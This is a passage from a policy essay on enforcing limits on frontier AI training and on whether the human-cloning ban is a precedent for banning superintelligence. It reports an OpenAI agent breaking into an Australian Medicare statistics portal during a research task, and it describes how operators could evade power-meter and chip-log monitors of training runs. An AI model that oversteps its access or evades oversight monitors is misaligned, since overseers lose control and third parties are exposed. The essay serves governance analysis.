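10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds ≈ 2.9 million chip-days

A chip-day is one chip working for one day, so 100,000 H100s would finish in 29 days.

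Newer chips would finish the run faster. Nvidia's B200 has a top speed of about 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second for the same kind of arithmetic. At 40 per cent of that speed, the run takes 1.3 million chip-days, which is 13 days on 100,000 chips or 29 days on about 44,000. A B200 draws up to 1,000 watts and an H100 up to 700, so the 44,000 newer chips would use over a third less electricity than the 100,000 older ones.

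The table shows the same calculation for sites and runs of different sizes. Site sizes are in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would do the same work.

| Site (H100-equivalents) | Approximate power | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | 29 days | 9½ months |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 29 days | 9½ months | 8 years |
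| 100 | 0.1 MW | 9½ months | 8 years | 79 years |

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that investigators can find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, unless the owner is hiding them, and that smaller sites are much harder to find. A developer with 1,000 chips might escape notice but would need eight years to reach 10^26 FLOP, by which time the model would be obsolete. The same developer could reach 10^24 FLOP in a month. If a regulator lowers its compute threshold to keep up with better training methods, it will also have to find smaller sites.

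### What a regulator can see from outside

A 10 MW site needs cooling towers or large chiller plants to remove its heat, and these look out of place beside a building of only 2,000 square metres. A 1 MW site can use the same air-cooled units as a hospital or a supermarket, and a 0.1 MW site fits inside a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program for classifying satellite images that recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* accordingly presents satellite images as one method among several. Electricity records also help, because data centres draw power steadily day and night, but cryptocurrency mines show the same pattern, and American officials have identified 137 of them.

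Sales records reveal more than satellite images. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has placed only 15 per cent of the total in particular buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. If those chips were as fast as H100s, they could do ten of the 29-day runs at once. They are probably scattered among many owners, but no public evidence rules out a large secret cluster.

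New chips are easier to track than old ones. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, and only three companies make the memory they need. A law could require manufacturers and dealers to report each chip's serial number, buyer and destination, and require owners to report any resale.

It would also need to cover cloud companies, because a developer that rents all its chips has no data center of its own and appears only as a customer account. The cloud company knows how many chips each customer uses and for how long, so it could identify large customers and report any whose use approached the threshold. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a similar rule for foreign customers of American cloud companies.

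These records show who could train a frontier model, but not who has. A company with 300,000 H100s has 27 million chip-days available every three months. An unapproved run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 11 per cent of them, which the company could attribute to heavier use of its chatbot.

### Logs and inspections

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), named after a DeepMind language model, proposes a way to inspect training runs in known data centres. Each chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the weights it was working on, and the developer would keep a transcript of every large run, including the data, the settings and saved copies of the model. Inspectors would pick chips at random, read their logs and check that each fingerprint matched a declared run. They could then repeat short stretches of the training to confirm that the transcript was genuine. Tracking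 chips from the factory would stop a company from leaving some of them undeclared.

Random sampling works well because a large run leaves evidence on every chip it uses. Suppose a company has a million chips and secretly trains on 100,000 of them. If inspectors check n chips at random, the chance that they miss the run is 0.9^n, which falls below 1 per cent after 44 chips. If the company trained for longer on only 10,000 chips, inspectors would have to check 459 to get the same odds, which is still less than one chip in 2,000.

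The weak point is the chip's own log, because the company under inspection controls the chip. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) think security features built into chips could ultimately give inspectors the clearest view, but that serious technical problems remain and owners might have to replace existing chips. They also propose separate devices that would intercept the data passing between chips or measure their power use. They expect a determined operator could get around all of this equipment until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence gathering are available sooner, but it is harder to say how well they would work.

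### Reading the power supply

Researchers have made the most visible recent progress on power meters, which an inspector can attach without trusting the chips. During training, power use rises and falls about once a second because thousands of chips calculate together, then draw less power while they exchange results. A site that serves customers' requests usually has no such regular pattern because the requests arrive at irregular times.

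Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter that sits outside a data centre and needs to take only two readings a second. When the operator hid nothing, their method recognised at least 96 per cent of training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. A day has 288 five-minute periods, so an innocent site would set off about three alarms a day. They therefore also tested a method that combines a day's readings and rarely raises a false alarm. The most successful disguise they tried escaped that test in 13 per cent of runs. In a small experiment, training a model equally well with that disguise took 93 per cent more computation.

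These figures are encouraging, but the power data came from a model of a data centre. Other machinery whose power use follows a similar rhythm could also trigger the alarm.

Experiments on real hardware have so far used single chips. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the current drawn by one Nvidia H200 and distinguished training from other work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models that were new to their program. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded what permitted work looked like and treated anything else as suspicious. This method caught all 188 episodes of hidden training in the main test, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

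At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms, since a real run would set off thousands of monitors together. It would be worse if the operator tampered with the recordings of permitted work. Kimpson found that the monitor could then miss training without any sign of failure, so inspectors would need to control the recordings and regularly test the monitor on work they knew to be training.

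It is much harder to measure how much computation took place. Different calculations use different amounts of energy, so the same amount of electricity can power very different amounts of work. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that in the worst case a power reading could not rule out hidden work exceeding the machine's full capacity in its declared mode. If inspectors could rerun the declared work and impose other restrictions, the most that could be hidden fell to 5.9 per cent of the machine's capacity. If the same percentage applied to 100,000 H100s, a company could still complete a hidden run of 10^26 FLOP in about 200 days.

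Training is also becoming harder to distinguish from serving customers. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time generating answers, as it does for customers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the boundary between the two may stop being reliable for regulation. Even a perfect meter could show only that a site was training something, not whether the model was an approved weather forecaster or a system the regulator had refused, so inspectors would still need the developer's transcripts.

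*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that an operator might spread one run over several smaller data centres. Results from checks on single buildings therefore have to go into a central record that totals related work.

### What employees could report

A frontier run involves engineers, data-centre staff, security teams and managers, many of whom would know whether the company had permission and could report it if it did not. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examined 30 well-known whistleblowers from 15 industries. At least 90 per cent worked for the organisation they reported, and at least 87 per cent seemed to act for moral reasons. Between 57 and 67 per cent suffered retaliation, and four received death threats.

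Half of the whistleblowers first complained inside the organisation, but more than 80 per cent eventually went outside it. Ryu also went outside in the Hwang case, contacting a television programme after leaving the laboratory. An AI whistleblower would need a better place to report. Beri and Baker recommend an office that accepts anonymous reports, protects the people who make them, and pays them 10 to 30 per cent of any resulting fine, as American financial regulators do.

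Their sample contains only people whose reports succeeded and became famous, so it cannot show how often employees stay silent. Timing is also a worry, because continuing misconduct typically lasted about three years where the dates were known, while an unapproved training run could be over in a month. The office would need to be able to send an inspector within days.

The reward might not be large enough either. If a company paid a fine of $1 million a day for a 29-day run, the whistleblower would receive between $2.9 million and $8.7 million. An engineer at a leading AI company may own shares worth more than that, and reporting the company could lower their value.

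*Certified Safe* describes better tracking of computation as urgent but says whistleblower protection can wait until approval rules are in force. Protecting whistleblowers first seems more sensible, because a legislature can do that now, while the tracking equipment is still experimental. Whistleblowers could also help detect secret research on better training methods. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that this research needs relatively few chips, so satellites and sales records are unlikely to reveal it.

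### When a company has to report itself

A regulator without meters or informants would depend on companies to report their own violations. OpenAI's breach of an Australian government website shows how slow self-reporting can be. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
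|---|---|---|
| 19 June | An OpenAI agent researching medical spending breaks into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach after reviewing past agent activity | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips at the agency responsible | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff at the agency see the email | 84 |
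| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness in its system | 88 |
| 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office | 92 |

OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese still complained that the company had taken "way too long" to tell the government (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). In the 83 days before OpenAI sent its email, a developer with 100,000 H100s could have finished two training runs of 10^26 FLOP and most of a third.

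A reporting deadline would have shortened only part of this delay. If OpenAI had been required to notify Australia within 15 days of discovering the breach, the email would have arrived about two weeks sooner. But OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover the breach, and a reporting deadline can't start until the company knows about it. The Australian government then lost another nine days, partly because the warning went to an inbox that staff checked once a day. A regulator of training runs would need an emergency contact who could act at any hour.

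OpenAI did not plan the breach and eventually reported it. A company that deliberately trained without permission would know about the violation from the first day and have strong reasons to conceal it. Self-reporting is therefore a poor way to catch deliberate violations, but it is useful for accidental ones, and the law could encourage it by reducing the penalty for a company that comes forward early.

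### What a fine has to outweigh

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would fine violators at least $1 million a day, or $365 million over a full year. A year of fines at that minimum would add less than 0.2 per cent to the $205 billion that Alphabet may invest in 2026. A training run on 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each costs $4.8 million a day, so the minimum fine would add about a fifth to its cost. Some companies would consider that worth paying to avoid a delay.

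A fine deters a company that cares only about money if

F > G ÷ p

where F is the fine, G is what the company gains by breaking the rule and p is the chance that the regulator catches it. Suppose a company expects to earn an extra $5 billion by finishing a model before its rivals and thinks it has an even chance of escaping. The fine must exceed $10 billion. At $1 million a day, the company would take 27 years to pay that much.

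European law comes closer, because the AI Act lets the Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more. The maximum is $12 billion for a company with $400 billion in sales but only $600 million for a young developer with $20 billion, which might gain just as much from the forbidden model. A fairer measure might combine turnover with the cost of the run.

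The formula also shows why better detection is worth paying for. If the regulator raised its chance of catching the company from 50 to 90 per cent, the necessary fine would fall from $10 billion to about $5.6 billion.

A regulator could also remove the gain directly by stopping the run or forbidding the company to use the finished model. The US Federal Trade Commission did something similar in 2021, when it required Everalbum, which made a photo storage app, to delete facial recognition algorithms it had developed with users' photos. Deletion is less effective once copies exist elsewhere or the company has used the model to improve its other products, so speed is important. A company stopped on the third day of a 29-day run has lost three days of computation and has almost nothing to sell.

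Rewards for obeying the rule can be smaller than penalties for breaking it, because they do not depend on catching anyone. The government could offer companies with clean records faster decisions on routine runs, or priority for grid connections. These benefits would influence a company that expected to need many more approvals, but would matter much less to one that thought its next model would put it permanently ahead.

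### Licences and the responsible person

Suspending a company's right to start large runs could hurt it more than a fine. In such a close race, a company suspended for six months could lose its lead. The regulator could leave existing models on the market, which would avoid punishing the customers and government agencies that depend on them. It would then also avoid the HFEA's problem of having a main penalty too severe to use.

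Companies may still treat fines and suspensions as business risks, but a company cannot serve a prison sentence for an executive. However, prosecutors and juries may hesitate to use very long sentences, such as the 20 years that the Sanders-Casar bill would allow, against an engineer who has misjudged a threshold. Such sentences also give an executive who has already broken the law more reason to hide it.

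It can also be hard to show who in a large company made the decision. One model is the HFEA's "person responsible". If that person fails in the role, the HFEA can revoke the licence, though the failure is not automatically a crime. An AI law could similarly require a named executive to sign each training plan, confirm that the records were complete and halt any run that went beyond its permission. The law could then make it a crime to approve an unlicensed run knowingly or to sign a false record.

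American accounting law already holds executives personally responsible for what they certify. Since 2002, the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company have had to certify its financial reports, and can go to prison for knowingly certifying a false one.

A company might name a junior manager as the person responsible for a training run so that the manager takes the blame. The law should require the named person to have direct authority over the data centre, including the power to stop a run without anyone's consent. Any superior who overruled that person would also become liable. Under British embryo law, someone covered by a licence who faces a charge can avoid conviction by proving that they took all practicable steps and exercised due diligence. The same defence would protect honest staff and give executives a personal reason to keep good records and ask the regulator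 about doubtful cases.

### Runs that move abroad

An American developer could avoid a law that applied only to American data centres by renting chips in another country, as John Zhang avoided American rules by transferring an embryo in Mexico. A government can require its own companies to seek permission wherever they train. It can also ban the sale of any model trained without an equivalent review. Neither measure would stop a foreign company that kept its model for internal use.

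Allied governments could close many of the gaps by sharing chip sales records, recognising each other's approvals and letting each other's inspectors visit. They would also have to agree on how to count computation. Otherwise a company could split a run between countries and stay below the threshold in each.

Rival governments would need much stronger evidence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. The paper proposes an agreement, led by the United States and China, that would forbid training above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents (16 cost about $500,000 in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored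 building, and inspectors would at first have continuous access to it.

The low limits are meant to prevent anyone from training dangerous models even as training methods improve, but they make hidden sites much harder to find. A site of 100 H100-equivalents could complete a run of 10^22 FLOP in about three days. The agreement would depend more on tracking chips from the factory and finding those already sold than on satellites. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight international proposals, four of which include approval before training. They found that the proposals generally focus more on monitoring known sites than on finding hidden ones.

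Inspectors from a rival country could also steal secrets. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) suggests installing specialised checking devices in each country's data centres and building a separate data centre that both sides have verified. That centre could rerun parts of the declared work and report whether the results matched, without revealing the model or its data. Each government would have to examine the devices closely enough to believe the other had not tampered with them. Much of this equipment has not been built yet, so an agreement signed next year would have to rely at first on inspectors inside the data centres, interviews with staff and each country's own intelligence agencies.

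## Whether the ban on human cloning is a precedent for banning superintelligence

Under an agreement to stop superintelligence, governments would give up a technology that might make them much richer and more powerful. Max Tegmark, an AI researcher at MIT who heads the Future of Life Institute, argues that they have done something like this before. In The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025), he says that human cloning could have made people a great deal of money, but the public found it disgusting and governments eventually banned it. To suggest that the ban worked, he asked, "How many human clones have you met on the street today?" Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024) reported that he wanted AI regulated like cloning and biological weapons.

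Tegmark spoke just after the release of the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be done safely and the public strongly supports it. *From Slaves to Synths?* reports that some 68,000 people had signed the statement by late 2025. Lawmakers have since proposed bans in the United States and Britain, Perrigo writes in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026).

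The argument from cloning has four steps:

1. Cloning a person became a realistic prospect in 1997, when scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep.
2. Many governments prohibited it.
3. Nobody has shown that a cloned child exists.
4. A prohibition can therefore hold back a technology that some people want.

The first three statements are true. The conclusion follows only if the prohibition is the reason there are no cloned children, and it supports a ban on superintelligence only if AI resembles cloning in the ways that made the prohibition work.

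### Which governments banned cloning

The Council of Europe's *Additional Protocol on the Prohibition of Cloning Human Beings* (1998) bans any attempt to create a person with the same nuclear genes as someone else, living or dead. It allows no exceptions, though a country can leave the treaty with a little over three months' notice.

The Independent reported that 19 countries signed the protocol on its first day. It came into force in March 2001, and by November 2025, 24 of the Council's 46 members had ratified it, according to the Council of Europe's *Chart of signatures and ratifications* (2025). Nine more, including France and Italy, had signed without ratifying. Britain and Germany had not signed, but their own laws ban reproductive cloning. The United States, Canada and Japan could have signed but did not. The Netherlands declared when it signed that "human being" means someone who has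 been born, which leaves room for research on cloned embryos.

More than 50 countries had also passed national laws banning human cloning, according to a 2007 United Nations University report covered in Live Science's *Ban Cloning or Prepare for Consequences*.

The US Congress never passed a ban on human cloning, although the first bill reached it within days of the news about Dolly the sheep, as The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States* recounts. In a 1998 letter sent only to research review boards, the FDA wrote that anyone who wanted to clone a person needed its permission, which it would refuse because of unresolved safety questions. It took no further action. By 2015 seven states had banned all human cloning, ten had banned only cloning to produce a child, and more than half had no law on the subject.

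### Claims and predictions of cloned babies

On 27 December 2002 a company called Clonaid announced the birth of a cloned girl named Eve. Its founders belonged to the Raelian movement, a religion that teaches that extraterrestrials created human life. The company promised that independent experts would compare the baby's DNA with her mother's. The journalist arranging the tests gave up within two weeks because he could not get access to the family, and said the story might be a hoax. Clonaid later claimed more births but never produced any evidence.

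Panayiotis Zavos, an American fertility specialist, said in 2009 that he had transferred 11 cloned embryos to four women and that none had a lasting pregnancy, but nobody has confirmed his account.

A secret human clone could exist, but most people who wanted to be the first to clone a human also wanted to be famous, and a simple DNA test would have proved their success. Probably no one has succeeded.

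Many people had expected someone to clone a human. In February 2001, *WIRED* magazine promised on its cover that it would happen within 12 months, as Karpf recounts in *The myth of technological inevitability*. The president of a cloning company told the magazine that somebody had probably done it already because it was "too bloody easy". In 2007, after scientists had cloned monkey embryos, a co-author of the United Nations University report told IPS that human clones were "absolutely inevitable".

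### Why there are no cloned children

If the law were the main reason no one has cloned a child, a cloned child should have been most likely where the law was weakest. In American states without a cloning law, the only legal obstacle was the FDA's disputed claim of authority, yet no cloned child was born there or in countries that threatened long prison sentences. Legal uncertainty may have been enough to deter people. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas describes how English investors neglected mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them.

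For most of this period, though, nobody knew how to clone a person safely. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts. Monkeys were even harder to clone. By 2010, a team in Oregon had produced a cloned fetus with a heartbeat, but it was miscarried after 81 days.

In January 2018 scientists in Shanghai announced the first monkeys cloned by Dolly's method, two macaques. The table shows the results.

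| Source of the copied cells | Embryos transferred | Surrogate mothers | Pregnancies | Surviving young |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fetus | 79 | 21 | 6 | 2 |
| Adults | 181 | 42 | 22 | 0 |

Two more monkeys were born from the adult cells but soon died. A customer who wanted a copy of a living person would need that adult-cell method. At the Shanghai success rate, a clinic would have to recruit dozens of women, many of whom would miscarry, and might still produce no healthy child. Cloned animals have also often been dangerously large at birth or had defective placentas, and both problems endanger the mother too. A doctor who tried this on women would face lawsuits and the loss of a medical licence even without a law against cloning.

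Cloning methods have improved. *The Scope and Nature of the Inquiry*, a chapter on the ethics of cloning, cites a 2020 study in which cloned macaques showed no sign of abnormal development. The years since 2018 are therefore a better test of the ban on human cloning than the two decades before, when the ban mostly forbade something scientists could not yet do.

Demand for human cloning was also weak. Most infertile couples can use IVF, with donated eggs or sperm if necessary, so few would need cloning. Tegmark imagines making money from a million improved copies of one person, but each clone would take about 18 years to grow up and would then be free to do something else.

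Disgrace probably mattered more. Only 9 per cent of Americans consider human cloning morally acceptable, according to Allwork.Space's *People are morally against cloning* (2026). Karpf points out that a university team that tried to clone a human would have to lie to its ethics board and falsify its annual reports. Every member would risk dismissal, and the junior scientists might never work in research again.

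But the law and the prospect of disgrace did not stop He Jiankui, who made gene-edited babies only six years after scientists showed how to cut DNA with CRISPR. His procedure was much easier than cloning, and he needed only a few couples to take part. His case suggests that the difficulty of cloning explains much of the success usually credited to the ban. Even so, China imprisoned him, and nobody is known to have repeated the experiment.

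The ban on human cloning and the public's revulsion helped keep the failure rate high by preventing scientists from practising, so technical difficulty is not a completely separate explanation for the absence of human cloning. Dog cloning provides some evidence for this. In 2005 Hwang Woo-suk's laboratory, whose human stem cells were fake, did clone a dog, but it took 1,095 embryos and 123 surrogate mothers to produce one surviving puppy. Companies kept practising and now sell cloned dogs for about $50,000, although only 27 per cent of Americans think cloning animals is acceptable. Scientists might have made human cloning reliable too if they had been free to fail hundreds of times.

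### How research cloning blocked a treaty

In December 2001 the UN General Assembly set up a committee to consider a treaty against reproductive cloning (United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning* (2002)). Hardly any government defended reproductive cloning, but governments disagreed about whether the treaty should also ban cloning embryos for research. Costa Rica proposed a draft that banned both, and the United States supported it. Belgium proposed a draft that banned only reproductive cloning and let each country set its own rules on cloning for research.

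Neither side would give way. Tauer (2004), in *International Policy Failures*, blames the collapse of the talks in late 2003 on the countries that insisted that the ban include research, and argues for considering the two questions separately. A year after the collapse, the negotiators gave up on a treaty and settled for a non-binding declaration.

Countries were divided even over the nonbinding United Nations Declaration on Human Cloning (2005). It asks them to ban every kind of human cloning "inasmuch as" it conflicts with human dignity and with protecting human life. Langlois (2017), in *The global governance of human cloning*, calls this wording ambiguous, because it could mean either that all human cloning offends human dignity or that countries need to ban only the kinds that do.

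The United Nations' *Legal Committee Recommends UN Declaration on Human Cloning to General Assembly* (2005) records what governments said when the committee voted. Britain and China both opposed reproductive cloning but voted against the declaration because it could be read as a ban on research. Singapore complained that opponents of research had "hijacked" a concern everyone shared. Norway, which banned cloning for both reproduction and research, voted no because it saw no point in a declaration without legal force.

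The UN General Assembly adopted the *United Nations Declaration on Human Cloning* on 8 March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. Only 44 per cent of the UN's 191 members voted for it.

Congress split in the same way. The House passed a ban on all human cloning by 265 votes to 162 in 2001, and passed it again in 2003, but the Senate never voted on it. In 2007 the House rejected a ban on reproductive cloning alone by 213 votes to 204. Opponents called such bills "clone-and-kill" laws, because scientists could create cloned embryos but would then have to freeze or destroy them. A narrow ban would also have taken away these opponents' best chance of getting a wider one.

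Britain avoided this trap by licensing research cloning and banning only the use that almost everyone opposed.

### The same dispute over useful AI

A ban on superintelligence could divide its supporters in much the same way. Tegmark wants AI tools that cure cancer and prevent traffic accidents. Hunt, in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, likewise says beneficial uses can flourish. But Scher and colleagues concede that their proposed treaty would give up some beneficial abilities, and they say it might have to last for decades. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) objects that AI already in use has the traits the Sanders-Casar bill would forbid. Britain rejected the cloning declaration to protect its research, and a government that sincerely opposed superintelligence could likewise reject a treaty that threatened its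 hospitals' best software.

The Sanders-Casar bill combines the narrow ban with the wider pause, and legislators could follow Tauer's advice and separate them. Cloning laws could make a similar separation by banning only the transfer of a cloned embryo to a womb, but AI development has no equivalent step. The same training run may produce a system that is better at medical research and can also design its own successor.

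A narrow ban would also give less protection than it does with cloning, because a dangerous model, unlike a cloned embryo in a freezer, can do harm without leaving the laboratory. Campaigners against superintelligence therefore have a better reason to insist on a wide ban than opponents of research cloning did, which makes a deadlock more likely. The British solution would be to ban what nearly everyone opposes and license closely related work that is disputed.

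### Other technologies that people gave up

Cloning is one of many technologies that governments or companies have delayed or abandoned. Maas lists others, including radiological weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft and a bomb hundreds of thousands of times more powerful than the one dropped on Hiroshima. Countries started or considered 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes, and most ended without a weapon. He thinks people underestimate how often this happens because they remember only the weapons that countries built. They may also assume afterwards that an abandoned technology could never have worked.

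AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* similarly argues that regulation can stop one industry while the rest of society carries on, and disputes the fear that a long AI pause would require a worldwide police state. It cites pauses in nuclear power, experiments to cool the climate, and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test vaccines. Some of these pauses have lasted about 50 years. It also mentions that no country has cloned its best soldiers.

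Many of the cases of restraint have more than one explanation. American nuclear power, for example, also suffered from high interest rates and slower growth in demand for electricity. Some of the restraint was only apparent. The Soviet Union signed the treaty against biological weapons but secretly kept making them.

AI Impacts also keeps a list, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, of cases where people had a strong reason to develop a technology and didn't. It reserves the term "resisted technological temptation" for cases where decision-makers held back because of harm to others or ethical concerns, and not because they would soon suffer themselves. Human cloning fits this definition poorly, because a doctor who produced a series of dead or disabled babies would be ruined almost at once, so many doctors may have resisted out of self-interest. An AI company, by contrast, can profit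 for years from models whose worst risks fall on everyone.

### Where AI differs

No large company staked its future on cloning people, whereas several of the world's richest companies are racing to build general AI, and their investors expect a return. AI Impacts' *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project* found that the three technologies it studied were worth hundreds of billions or even trillions of dollars, but that it was unclear who could have collected the money. AI developers already earn money from subscribers. The study also found that scientists have the most influence early in a technology's development, a stage AI has already passed.

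Maas accepts that AI lacks several features that made restraint easier elsewhere, such as strong public aversion and a long period of development with nothing to sell. People use AI every day without the disgust they feel about cloning, although polls have found strong majorities against building machines smarter than people.

A ban on superintelligence would also be harder to enforce than a ban on human cloning, because models can be copied. Anyone who obtained the weights of a superintelligent model could run many copies, while each clone would need a new egg and a new pregnancy, so one illegal birth would do little to make the next one easier. One violation could defeat a ban on superintelligence, whereas a cloning ban would be a success if 99 per cent of clinics obeyed it.

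A frontier training run is much harder to hide than an attempt at cloning, so AI is easier to control in that respect. AI Impacts says that innovation rarely moves to another country when regulation suppresses it at home, but this is less reassuring when Chinese developers are already only months behind.

Rivalry between countries may be the most important difference between cloning and superintelligence. Germany could ban cloning even if other countries did not, because a cloned child elsewhere would not threaten it. The failure of the UN treaty therefore did little damage. A country that gave up superintelligence on its own could lose a military advantage and still suffer if a rival's system escaped control.

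*Are we Doomed to an AI Race? (2026)* uses game theory to argue that stopping can still be in a country's own interest under certain conditions. Suppose, for example, that two countries each value winning the race at 100 points and losing it at −50. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. If either races, there is also a chance of losing control of the technology, in which case each country loses 1,000 points.

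| | Rival stops | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of losing control: stop | 0 | −97.5 |
| 5% chance of losing control: race | +45 | −26.25 |
| 10% chance of losing control: stop | 0 | −145 |
| 10% chance of losing control: race | −10 | −77.5 |

At 5 per cent, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does. At 10 per cent, it does better by stopping if its rival stops and racing if its rival races. Above a threshold of about 9 per cent, both countries would keep an agreement if each could be sure the other would too, so whether it holds depends on verification. Below that threshold, each would be tempted to cheat even with perfect verification, so the agreement would also need penalties.

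### How far the precedent reaches

Human cloning is a counterexample to the claim that people will inevitably build whatever they can. Karpf argues that calling a technology inevitable lets its promoters avoid explaining why anyone should want it. Cloning also shows that governments can ban something before it works, and that they do so more easily when the ban leaves out disputed research.

The ban on human cloning cannot show that a ban on superintelligence would hold against rich companies and rival armies, because neither has challenged it. Arms control is a closer test. Hunt points to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which 98 per cent of countries have ratified. It has inspectors, and it binds countries that might gain from cheating, though Syria used chemical weapons after joining. Chemical weapons were also of limited military use and had few civilian customers, so governments gave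 up much less by joining than they would under a ban on superintelligence.
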